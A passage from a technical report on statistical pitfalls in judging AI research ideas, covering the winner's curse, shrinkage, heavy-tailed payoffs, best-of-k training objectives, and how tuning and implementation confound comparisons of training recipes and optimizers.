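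Picking the highest-scoring ideas favors those with noisy results, and collecting more winners does not remove this bias. Suppose all ideas are equally good, but half make training less stable. Noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for the stable ideas and 2 for the unstable ones. If a team keeps every idea that scores at least 2 above average, it will keep 2.3% of the stable ideas and 15.9% of the unstable ones, so 87% of the ideas it keeps will be unstable.

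When a team picks the idea with the best result, precise measurement is a disadvantage. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives an example from auctions, where the winner's curse got its name. Ten bidders estimate the value of an item that is worth the same to all of them, and the highest estimate wins. A bidder who knows the exact value wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. An idea that a team had tested until the noise was gone would rank first just as rarely against nine equally good ideas tested once each.

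Unstable ideas also fill the bottom of the ranking, so a judge trained on every result can learn that they are no better on average. Reinforcement learning on all of a model's proposals is similarly protected, because bad luck lowers an idea's probability about as much as good luck raises it. Random pairs of ideas from a complete record are fairly safe too, because two equally good ideas each win half the time even if one is noisier. The danger is greatest when low-scoring ideas are missing, as they often are from published papers, which leave out many failures, and from Si and colleagues' search, which in part of each batch shows the model only earlier ideas that beat the baseline.

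The winner's curse can return even after a judge has trained on complete records. If a team uses the judge to score a thousand proposals and runs the one with the highest forecast, it will tend to pick a proposal that the judge has overrated. Scoring the proposals again won't correct this if the judge makes the same error each time.

### Repeating the winner and shrinking its score

Re-running the winner with a new seed gives a result with independent noise. In the example with 16 ideas, the winner scores 2.5 above average in the first run and is expected to score 1.25 above average in the second. The estimate is unbiased only if the team uses the second result alone. Averaging the two results gives 1.88, which is still too high. Re-running several of the top ideas can also improve the choice of winner, but picking the best of the new results brings back a smaller version of the bias.

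Shrinkage corrects the score without another run. It pulls each noisy estimate toward the average in proportion to how noisy it is:

> shrunken estimate = μ + h² × (measured result − μ)

This is the weighted average used earlier to combine an expert's opinion with an experiment, with the average idea in place of the expert's guess. In the example, shrinkage reduces the winner's lead from 2.5 to 1.25. If the assumptions hold, the remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.71, compared with 1 for a single new run. Averaging both runs gives 1.88 and halves the noise variance, which raises h² to two thirds. The shrunken estimate is again 1.25, but the standard deviation of its error falls to 0.58.

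Shrinkage can also change which idea ranks first. Suppose the true effects average zero with a variance of 1. An unstable idea's score of 3, with a noise variance of 4, shrinks to 0.6, while a steady idea's score of 2, with a noise variance of 1, shrinks to 1.0. A judge trained on the shrunken scores would no longer favor ideas just because their results are noisy.

But shrinkage needs a good estimate of the spread of the true effects. A team can subtract the noise variance from the variance of its results, but 16 results give only a rough answer. If their variance is 2 and the noise variance is known to be 1, the estimate of h² is 0.5, with a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.79. In *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the "winner's curse" arising from selection*, the statistician Andrew Gelman recommends a multilevel model, which estimates the average and the spread from many experiments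 together. In the Amazon study, a Bayesian correction of this kind removed the bias when the assumed distribution of true effects was right. If a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, assuming a normal distribution will shrink the most valuable results too much.

Hu and Tang compared both remedies on 151 runs with 16 selection questions. The average true gain in these runs was 6.2 points. For the fresh test, they scored only the starting instruction and the current one on questions the program had never used.

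| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-set score | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 fresh questions | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 fresh questions | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 fresh questions | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage removed nearly all of the average bias without extra evaluations, but it corrected too much on TREC and too little on the other tasks. With greedy acceptance, the bias in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. The test with 64 fresh questions used a tenth as many evaluations as the search and was much more accurate. Even so, its typical error was almost as large as the average gain, so a judge would need many such results to learn much from them.

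### Separate data for searching and choosing

A search program can also set aside some data that it cannot access. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents competing in 30 past contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Earlier agents had improved for a while and then got worse. Researchers had blamed overfitting, meaning that the agents had fitted their solutions too closely to the data used to score them.

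AIRA2 divides the labelled data once, at random. The agents train on 80% of it, a separate program scores their solutions on another 10% to guide the search, and the last 10% serves only to choose the final solution. The agents never see the labels for either 10%. In the comparison version, the agents made their own splits and reported their own scores.

The comparison version reached an average percentile rank of 56.8 among the human competitors after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours. With the fixed, hidden splits, the agents reached 71.8 and then 76.0. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then tested whether the agents were overfitting. If so, solutions chosen by their search score should have done worse on the real test as the search continued. Those solutions kept improving, and choosing solutions by their score on the untouched 10% made only a marginal difference. The researchers conclude that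 the earlier decline came from evaluation noise, such as lucky splits that made poor solutions look good.

The test is good evidence against overfitting in searches of this length, though the researchers warn that longer ones might still overfit. It is weaker evidence that noise alone caused the earlier failures, because the new protocol fixed the splits, hid the answers and took scoring away from the agents all at once. At least one of those failures was a bug that gave perfect scores on any split, which a hidden evaluation would also prevent.

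A fixed split also gives all candidates the same questions, which cancels part of the noise when comparing them. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured how much selection bias remains in that case. Their program, Orcetra, automatically chooses and tunes standard models for tabular data. With a 60-second limit, it appeared to beat two established programs, winning on 57.1% of 513 datasets. They found that Orcetra had scored every candidate on the test data and kept the best score, and that it had typically run for 120 seconds instead of 60. After they fixed both faults, its share of wins on a sample of 143 datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Selecting on the test data accounted for 4.8 points in a direct comparison on 104 datasets, and they attribute most of the rest to the extra computing time.

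Zhang and Zhao measured how the bias grows by comparing the best test score among the first K candidates with the test score of the candidate that separate validation data would have picked. The average difference was 0.11 points of accuracy for 2 candidates, 0.13 for 10 and 0.27 for 80, though few searches reached 80. A standard upper bound, which treats the errors in the scores as independent, was 1.30 points. The bound is higher partly because it is measured from the average candidate, while the observed differences are measured from one that was already well chosen. Zhang and Zhao attribute much of the gap to the shared test data. The bias could still decide a close comparison, since Orcetra's median lead over its better rival was only 0.10 points on the datasets scored by accuracy.

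Testing models on the same questions cannot cancel the noise between training runs, such as the 7.7-point range in the Greek experiment. A hidden test set can give an unbiased score for one trained model, but researchers need new training runs to find out whether the model scored well because of the idea behind it.

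## When a few breakthroughs carry most of the value

The winner's curse calculations assumed that true effects follow a normal distribution, in which almost nothing lies more than four standard deviations from the average. If real payoffs are far more unequal than that, a judge can be right about nearly every idea and still miss most of the value. Measurement errors can also be very unequal, and then the most impressive results come mostly from error.

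### Heavy tails

A distribution's tail, the part that covers extreme values, is heavy if those values become rare more slowly than exponentially. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard formal definition, which requires that the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(tx), grow without limit as x increases, for every positive t.

The simplest example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible value is 1, then

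> P(value > x) = x^(−α)

and a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.15, the mean is α/(α − 1), or 7.7, but half of all ideas are worth less than 1.8. The best share p of ideas carries a share p^((α − 1)/α) of the total value, so the best 1 in 200 carries half of it.

A sample of 100 results contains none of the top 0.5% of ideas with probability 0.995^100, or 61%. In those cases the sample average is typically about half the true mean. In the other 39% it is 1.8 times the true mean on average. Halving the typical error of an average takes four times as many results when values are normally distributed, but about 200 times as many with this Pareto distribution. A team would need 598 results for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the top ideas.

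### Evidence from A/B tests

Some of the best measurements come from A/B tests, in which a company shows a new feature to some users and compares them with the rest. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analyzes 1,466 tests at Microsoft's search engine Bing, with an average of 19 million users each. The main measure was the share of searches in which people found what they wanted. The measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.063%, but the middle half of them spanned only 0.036%, compared with 0.085% in a normal distribution with the same standard deviation.

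They treated each result as a true effect plus normal noise, and fitted the true effects with a Student's t-distribution, whose tails fall off like a Pareto distribution's. They estimated α at 1.15, the value in the example above. Three other short-term measures gave 0.84 to 1.32. Two measures of long-term use, which Bing's engineers consider more important, gave about 4, a much thinner tail. But the results on those two measures varied about as much as they would from noise alone, so they are weak evidence about the ideas. According to a later version of the paper, quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing*, the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains.

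Heavy tails favor many small tests. Suppose a company divides N users among tests of n users each, so that the noise in each test has standard deviation σ/√n. An idea is almost certain to stand out if its true effect is, say, seven times the noise. With a Pareto tail, the expected value from ideas above a threshold c is proportional to c^(−(α − 1)), so one test is worth an amount proportional to n^((α − 1)/2). The company can run N/n tests, which gives

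> total value ∝ N × n^((α − 3)/2)

If α is below 3, the exponent is negative and smaller tests are better. If α is above 3, a small test is nearly worthless because its result is rarely strong enough to change a decision, so a few large tests are better. Azevedo and colleagues calculate that a Bing test with 1 million users would capture 75% of the value of one with 20 million. If the company had twenty equally promising ideas and could build them for free, twenty small tests would be worth 15 times as much as one large test. The published version, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020), reaches the same general conclusion.

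The Bing estimates are weak evidence about machine learning, because the researchers warn against applying them to other settings and nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for ideas about training models. Some accounts attribute a large share of progress in pretraining to a few innovations, but small experiments often show a long tail of harmful results. Hu and Tang found this for rewritten instructions. In Si and colleagues' search, GPT-5's algorithmic changes to the pretraining recipe gave an average loss of 3.894, which was 0.64 worse than the old recipe, while the best change improved on it by only 0.085.

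How much of the value comes from a few top results also depends on how value is measured. The best recipe from that search, proposed by Claude Opus 4.5, lowered the loss by only 3.5%, but it cut the time needed to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7.

### How training can miss the tail

A label that records only which idea won gives a breakthrough no more weight than a marginal improvement. Suppose 1 idea in 200 is a breakthrough, and breakthroughs carry half of the total value. Only about 1% of random pairs would contain one, so a judge that always ranked breakthroughs last but was right about every other pair would score about 99% and miss half of the value.

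Clipping, which replaces any reward above a limit with the limit itself, also removes differences among the largest gains. With a limit of 10, gains of 10 and 100 get the same reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a similar effect, because an extreme reward also increases the standard deviation. If one idea in a group of G beats the others and the others all have equal rewards, its advantage is √(G − 1), or about 11.3 in a group of 128, however large its lead.

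Training on average reward can also favor safe ideas over risky ones that would improve the best result. In an example adapted from *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026), a safe choice always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky one gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. The safe choice has twice the average reward. But if a team makes two attempts and keeps the better result, the expected reward is 0.5 from two safe choices, 0.44 from two risky ones and 0.625 from one of each. When Si and colleagues trained a model with GRPO, the average reward rose but the best idea did not improve.

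### Rewarding the best of a group

One remedy is to train for max@k, the expected best reward among k attempts. When each attempt simply passes or fails, max@k is pass@k, the probability that at least one attempt passes. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight model on programming problems. Ordinary GRPO raised pass@1 from 21.1% to 25.7% but lowered pass@128 from 54.1% to 51.6%.

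Their alternative uses every subset of k attempts in a group and credits each member with the subset's best reward. The earlier group of four ideas, with gains of 8, 5, 1 and −2 thousandths, has six pairs when k is 2. The idea with a gain of 8 is the best in all three of its pairs, so its credit is (8 + 8 + 8)/6, or 4. The other credits are 3, 2.3 and 2.3. Once the mean is subtracted, the best idea has 93% of the positive credit, compared with 71% under average reward. Training for max@k raised max@k by up to 3.7 points over other methods.

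The size of the rewards mattered too. With a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, GRPO lowered pass@1 to 9.2%. With a reward equal to the share of tests passed, pass@1 was 25.7%. This shows the value of partial credit for imperfect programs, which is different from extra credit for a breakthrough.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, used a smoother objective,

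> log(average of e^(βR))

where R is the reward. Each attempt gets a weight proportional to e^(βR). As *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) explains, a β near zero corresponds to training on average reward, and a very large β to training on the maximum. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that a large β made early training unstable, while a small one left too little signal later. They therefore set β separately for each group, so that the weights are about as concentrated as if half of the attempts shared them equally. For the four gains above, the weights would be 76%, 20%, 3% and 1%.

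The researchers trained an open model on one problem at a time, with 25,600 attempts per problem for about $500. On one task, writing a fast GPU program for an operation used in protein folding, the trained model's best program took 1,161 microseconds. The best human entry took 1,371, and the best of 25,600 attempts without training took 5,390. The method also set a record on a mathematics problem posed by Paul Erdős, though the untrained model's best attempt beat the previous record too. The trained system also built on its own earlier solutions, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the objective.

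*CURIO* (2026) warns that strongly favoring the current best ideas may reduce exploration of directions that are promising but score poorly at first. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) instead trains several models together, each of which makes one attempt. Compared with training a single model, this raised pass@k on Sudoku by 6.2 points with three models, 6.1 with five and 2.2 with eight.

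Poiani and colleagues prove that learning to maximize the best of K attempts can take K times as many samples as learning to maximize the average. A small probability of a large payoff matters more when there are many attempts, so the learner must estimate that probability more precisely.

Noise makes this problem worse because the best of several results is partly luck. Suppose one kind of idea has a true gain of 0.010 and noise of 0.008, and another has no true gain but noise of 0.016. The best of 16 results averages 0.024 for the first kind and 0.028 for the second, so training for the maximum would favor the useless kind. With the exponential weights, normal noise with standard deviation σ raises an idea's expected weight as much as an extra true gain of βσ²/2 would. Setting β separately for each group has the same drawback as GRPO's division by the spread, because β rises as the differences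 within a group shrink, so differences due only to luck affect the weights as much as real ones would.

These experiments mostly used exact or nearly exact rewards, so they don't show how well the methods would work with noisy research results. In one exception, Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed candidates for a second GPU program on three machines of the same type. A different candidate was fastest on each machine, and none was significantly faster than the best human entry.

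### When the errors have the heavy tail

If the errors in a reward R have a heavy tail, the average of e^(βR) is infinite for any positive β, however good or bad the ideas are. Real rewards are finite, but a few huge errors can still dominate the training signal.

Kwa and colleagues show that this danger extends beyond exponential weights. They write a measured score as V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error. If X has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than V's, the average true value of ideas scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all ideas as the threshold rises, so extreme selection achieves nothing. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. If X has a light enough tail, such as that of a normal distribution, and V has no upper limit, stricter selection keeps finding better ideas.

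A very high score most likely comes from a good idea and some luck if errors are normally distributed, but from an ordinary idea and one enormous error if they are heavy-tailed.

When bugs can inflate results, a slightly higher result can imply a much smaller true effect. Suppose true effects and noise are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, and in 1% of experiments a bug adds 10 to the result. A result of 5 implies an expected true effect of about 2.4. A result of 6 implies an expected true effect of about zero, because a bug is now the more likely explanation. A result of 10 also implies about zero. A program that keeps only the highest of a thousand results would almost always keep one inflated by a bug.

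Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models that score text and found that the scores had mostly light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They didn't measure the errors separately from the true values. Experimental errors may well have heavier tails, since a leak of test data can produce a far larger gain than a change of random seed would. Azevedo and colleagues discarded tests with signs of technical faults because a few flukes could make the true values of the ideas appear to have a heavy tail.

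A bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, which is a good argument for clipping. But clipping caps extreme results whether they come from a breakthrough or a bug, so it limits the damage from errors but also removes the extra credit for the best ideas.

### When to believe a striking result

If the true effects of ideas have a heavy tail and noise is normal, a large measured effect should be discounted by a smaller percentage than a modest one. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, calculated this for a typical Bing test and cited evidence of heavy tails at Facebook and eBay too. The first two heavy-tail estimates below follow from their thresholds for adopting an idea, and the other estimates were calculated for this report from their fitted distributions. Effects are in percent.

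| Measured effect | Standard errors above zero | Estimate with heavy-tailed ideas | Estimate with normal ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.054 | 2.4 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| 0.081 | 3.6 | 0.050 | 0.031 |
| 0.134 | 6.0 | 0.125 | 0.053 |

The normal formula overestimates the modest result and underestimates the striking ones. But if large errors are as common as breakthroughs, striking results are less trustworthy than the table implies. At Bing, a 12% jump in revenue once set off an alert that usually indicates a bug, and only further analysis showed that the gain was real.

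The probability that a striking result is real depends on how often breakthroughs and errors each produce one. Suppose 1 idea in 200 is a breakthrough, and 1 experiment in 100 has an error that looks just as good. Then only a third of striking results are real. If all the errors are accidents that recur in 1% of re-runs, and a real breakthrough succeeds again 95% of the time, a successful re-run with a new seed raises the probability that the result is real to 98%.

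If half of the errors are bugs that repeat as reliably as a real effect, the same re-run raises the probability that the result is real to only 50%. A second successful re-run with independently written code, which would repeat the bug perhaps 1% of the time, raises it to 99%. Only about 1.5% of ideas would produce a striking result, so even ten extra runs for each of them would add only 15% to the total number of runs. A system that rewards the best of a group could wait for these checks before giving a striking result its full reward.

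## Separating a good idea from good implementation and tuning

A second, independently written version of the code can expose a bug that repeated runs of the first would share. But two correct programs can also give different results for the same idea if people choose different hyperparameters for them, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that the model does not learn. The implementation and tuning term in the measurement equation covers both problems.

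Suppose that replacing RMSNorm with LayerNorm truly lowers the loss by 4 thousandths, as in the earlier invented example. One executor keeps the learning rate that suited the old recipe. This raises the new recipe's loss by 6 thousandths, so the executor records a gain of −2. A second executor tunes both recipes and records a gain of 4. A third tunes only the new recipe, leaving the old one's loss 8 thousandths higher than it could be, and records a gain of 12.

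Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a similar reversal in *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks*. They tested a published schedule that slows learning in some layers of an image classifier. The schedule beat a uniform rate in two of six architectures when the base learning rate was 0.01, and in five when it was 0.1. The schedule lowers the average learning rate, which does more harm when the base rate is already too low. To separate this effect from the benefit of treating layers differently, they also trained models with the schedule's average rate in every layer. In longer runs with tuned baselines, layerwise schedules made no practical difference in two of three architectures.

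### Data recipes that change places

Data teams often compare collections of training text by training a small model on each with identical hyperparameters, which seems fair. The team that trains the large model then tunes the hyperparameters for the chosen collection. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* therefore defines the best data recipe as the one with the lowest loss after tuning:

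> best recipe = the D that minimizes [the lowest L(D, λ) over all hyperparameter settings λ]

where L(D, λ) is the validation loss of the large model trained on data D with settings λ.

The researchers showed how easily the usual comparison can go wrong. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a collection of web text, and on a more strictly deduplicated version, using two similar learning rates that were both close to the best one. DCLM gave better validation loss and benchmark scores than the stricter version at the lower rate, but worse ones at the higher rate. They also compared six mixtures of higher- and lower-quality web text using a 1-billion-parameter model. At a learning rate of 0.003, the mixture with 70% higher-quality text looked best. After tuning, it was more than 0.05 worse than the mixture with 50%, a gap several times the run-to-run noise of 0.008 in the earlier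 examples.

They explain the reversals by looking at a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step reduces the validation loss by approximately

> ηa − η²b/2

Here a measures how well the update from the training data aligns with the direction that lowers the validation loss, and b measures how sharply the validation loss curves along that update. Only a matters at a tiny learning rate, but b can reverse the order at a larger one.

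For example, suppose recipe A has a = 1 and b = 4, and recipe B has a = 0.9 and b = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, A reduces the loss by 0.0098 and B by 0.0089. At 0.2, A reduces it by 0.12 and B by 0.14. The ranking of the two recipes reverses at a learning rate of 0.1.

The proposed remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 0.00001 and 0.000001, and rank the recipes by validation loss. According to the one-step formula, this ranking would be stable, but it could still be wrong. In the example, a tiny learning rate would favor A, even though the best possible single step reduces the loss by 0.20 with B and only 0.125 with A. The evidence that the ranking usually matches the one found after tuning comes from experiments and from a proof for random-feature models, which are simple networks that train only their last layer.

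The experiments covered 23 data recipes: ten mixtures of sources, six levels of quality filtering, four versions of DCLM with stricter removal of repetition, and three established web collections. The researchers tuned the large models, which had 774 million and 1 billion weights, by searching a grid of 72 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a setting that steadily shrinks the weights). They then checked how well three kinds of small model, with 70 to 125 million weights, predicted how the recipes ranked on the tuned large models.

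The rank correlation between the small models and the tuned 774-million-weight model was below 0.75 with standard learning rates, but above 0.92 for all three kinds with small learning rates. A team that tested only the top few recipes from the small runs with standard learning rates could end up with a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe would give.

Tuning one large model on all 23 recipes with the full grid would take 1,656 runs, and the whole study used more than 20,000. The new protocol needs only one small run per recipe. That run can probably stop early, since the smallest model's ranking had a correlation above 0.95 after 3,000 of 11,000 steps. Results at tiny learning rates also varied less between seeds.

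This is strong evidence that the protocol works for comparing training data, at least for models of up to 1 billion weights trained on each text once. It would suit other ideas less well. Many architecture changes are useful because they let a model train at a higher learning rate, and a test at a tiny rate would miss that benefit.

### Faster optimizers and weak baselines

AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and many papers have claimed that newer optimizers reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this advantage to poorly tuned baselines. Several of those papers had taken their AdamW settings from the 2020 recipe for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights.

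The researchers tuned 11 optimizers separately because the same settings would not have suited them all. Lion, an alternative to AdamW, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. The researchers changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no further change did. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data. For six more, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values depended on scale. For models with 1.2 billion weights, they extrapolated the settings from smaller models.

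To measure speed, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss as a function of the number of training tokens. They then calculated

> speedup = tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss / tokens the new optimizer needs

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The leading ones, including Muon and Soap, process each layer's updates as a matrix instead of adjusting every weight separately. Their speedup over AdamW fell from as much as 1.4 times on the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. At that size, AdamW averaged 67.2% on the benchmarks and Muon 67.0%. The original Soap paper, one of the few to tune its baseline separately, claimed the speedup closest to the one measured.

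Implementation affected some of these comparisons too. The paper that introduced the optimizer Sophia tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate unusually low. When Wen, Hall and colleagues used shuffled data, they found no significant speedup from Sophia on models with fewer than 500 million weights.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the speedup declines with model size. The researchers found that Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights when they adjusted the learning rate for each model size using the μP theory and reduced the weight decay in proportion to layer width. When they kept both settings constant, the advantage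 quickly disappeared. Even when they reduced both in proportion to width, which works well for AdamW, Muon's speedup fell below 1.1 times at the largest size.

Speedups are this sensitive because the loss falls very slowly as computation increases. If the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, a 2% change in loss corresponds to about a 40% change in computation. In one example from Wen, Hall and colleagues, better choices of batch size and warm-up length lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263, or 1.1%. By the same formula, that corresponds to about 21% of the computation, twice the advantage they measured for the best optimizers at 1.2 billion weights.

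It isn't clear which account of the decline is right. Wen, Hall and colleagues checked their extrapolated settings at 1.2 billion weights with a full search for AdamW, so Muon's settings may not have been as good. The experiments also used different batch sizes, which alone can affect the ranking. A concurrent benchmark by Semenov and colleagues placed the optimizer Mars above Muon, the reverse of the result from Wen, Hall and colleagues, and they attribute most of the disagreement to the benchmark's much smaller batches. A judge trained on any one of these comparisons would learn about one team's choice of learning rate and batch size as well as about the optimizers.

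In 2018, Gábor Melis and colleagues reported that LSTMs, an older kind of language model, could beat newer designs after careful tuning. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) reports a similar result for LAMB, an optimizer designed for very large batches. After tuning, the older Adam optimizer reached a pretraining loss of 1.277, compared with 1.342 for LAMB.

### Ideas carried out by researchers

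The executor matters even more when an idea takes weeks of human work. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea from among them, without knowing its source. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about it. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

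Experts had scored the written proposals in an earlier study, so the researchers could compare scores from before and after the experiments. All scores are out of 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

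Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas also finished lower, but with only 43 projects, the final differences were not significant. Before the experiments, reviewers had often assumed that a method would work. Afterwards they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs.

Differences in execution probably don't explain the larger drop. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally on code quality and on how closely the work followed the original idea. The executors made about three changes per idea, all to experimental details such as the choice of dataset. In six AI projects, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding those six didn't change the result.

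Random assignment makes the average comparison between human and AI ideas fair, because skilled and less skilled executors should be spread evenly across both groups. It doesn't make the label on any single idea reliable, because each idea had only one executor and a low score could mean a poor idea or a poor attempt. This may be one reason scores before and after execution were almost unrelated within each group. For overall quality, the rank correlation was 0.12 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, though with so few projects a moderate relationship is still possible.

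### One executor and one recipe

Having the same executor test every idea in the same codebase is a simple way to reduce differences in execution. Jaffe and Sherburn, for example, use a single coding agent for all the proposals in TasteVal. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, did this for dozens of proposed changes to the Transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Most of the changes did not help, and those that did were mostly small, made the model larger or slower, or had originally been developed in the same codebase.

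To check whether their own code was at fault, they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review it. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct. Poor tuning was another possible explanation, so they tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. The best lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes to a model with 1.2 billion weights. After they corrected for the number of tests, only two changes improved the average benchmark score significantly, by 0.9 and 0.7 points. HybridNorm, the change that gained 0.7 points, failed to train at 3 billion weights with any of three seeds.

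Using a shared recipe takes fairly little compute. Running each change and the baseline once took about 2,600 chip-hours at the smaller size. But a shared recipe can still favor ideas that happen to suit it. HyperConnections, a change to the links between layers, scored 2 points below the baseline, but the shared code could not support part of the original design. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that HybridNorm might train successfully with other settings.

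*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk et al., 2026) provides terms for this limitation. A controlled comparison can correctly measure a change's effect in one recipe (internal validity) without showing that the change would help in another (external validity). Using one executor removes differences between executors from the comparison, but the result may still depend on how the idea interacts with that executor's methods.

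### Several implementations of each idea

Independent implementations can reveal how much a result depends on the executor. Suppose executors' results for an idea vary with standard deviation e, and runs of the same code vary with standard deviation σ. If m executors each do r runs, the variance of the average result is

> e²/m + σ²/(mr)

If e and σ are both 1, four runs of one implementation give a variance of 1.25, while one run of each of four implementations gives 0.5. Writing code is often the larger expense, however. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

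> r = (σ/e) × √(cost of an implementation / cost of a run)

If e and σ are equal and an implementation costs nine times as much as a run, each implementation should get three runs.

In their study of human-executed ideas, Si, Hashimoto and Yang paid executors $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,600 per idea before computing and review costs. Implementing every idea two more times would have added roughly $227,000. Coding agents are much cheaper, but copies of the same agent may make the same mistakes, and all executors may do worse on complicated ideas.

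### Equal tuning budgets

Tuning each idea separately tests whether it can work well, rather than whether it suits the old settings. The baseline needs as many tuning attempts as the new idea, partly because the winner's curse favors whichever recipe gets more. If the results are also equally noisy, this advantage cancels out.

The compute needed rises in proportion to the number of settings tried. With 16 settings for each configuration, Zhao and colleagues' comparison at 1.2 billion weights would have taken about 41,000 chip-hours. Equal tuning budgets can still be unfair, because an idea that adds several hyperparameters needs a wider search than one that adds none, and the old recipe may start from settings that other teams have refined for years.

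A team can show how much an idea depends on tuning by reporting its expected best score for different budgets. Suppose the team has tried n random settings and sorted the gains from lowest, x₁, to highest, xₙ. If it draws k of these results at random, with repeats allowed, the expected best is

> sum over i of xᵢ × [(i/n)^k − ((i − 1)/n)^k]

The term in brackets is the probability that the i-th result is the best one drawn. In an invented example, four settings of idea A give gains of −10, 0, 2 and 12 thousandths, and four settings of idea B give 3, 4, 5 and 6.

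| Settings tried | Expected best gain, A | Expected best gain, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 8.7 | 5.6 |

A team should prefer B if it can make only one attempt and A if it can make four. Recording a single winner for the pair of ideas would hide this difference.

The calculation needs no extra runs if the team has kept all its tuning results. But it can't distinguish an idea that responds well to tuning from one whose results are merely noisy, since both have a high expected best result. To check, the team can rerun each idea's best setting with new seeds. The curve also depends on the range of settings searched, so a range chosen for the old recipe would still put a new idea at a disadvantage.

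### Ease of implementation as part of an idea's value

Removing every effect of implementation would also hide how much an idea depends on tuning, which a team needs to know. Narang and colleagues argue that a useful improvement should not depend heavily on its hyperparameters. An idea that works with the first reasonable settings a team tries saves time and money, and is less likely to fail in a large run that it can attempt only once.

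Suppose idea A would lower the loss by 10 thousandths, but a team's executor has a 30% chance of building it correctly. Idea B would lower the loss by 5 thousandths and has a 90% chance. If the team keeps the old recipe after a failure, the expected gain is 3 thousandths from A and 4.5 from B, so B is better. With a more capable executor, the chances might rise to 80% and 95%. The expected gains would then be 8 and 4.75, so A would be better.

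A judge trained only on the first executor's results would keep favoring B after the executor improved. The training records should therefore list whether the implementation worked separately from the measured gain, along with which executor did the work and how many settings it tried. A judge could then learn to predict both how much an idea would help and how likely a given executor is to make it work.

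## How well short, cheap runs rank candidates

Testing several settings and implementations of every idea multiplies the number of runs, so teams try to make each run use less compute, most simply by stopping it early. The best evidence on whether early results rank candidates correctly comes from architecture search and hyperparameter search, where researchers have trained thousands of candidates both briefly and fully.

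### Tables of finished experiments

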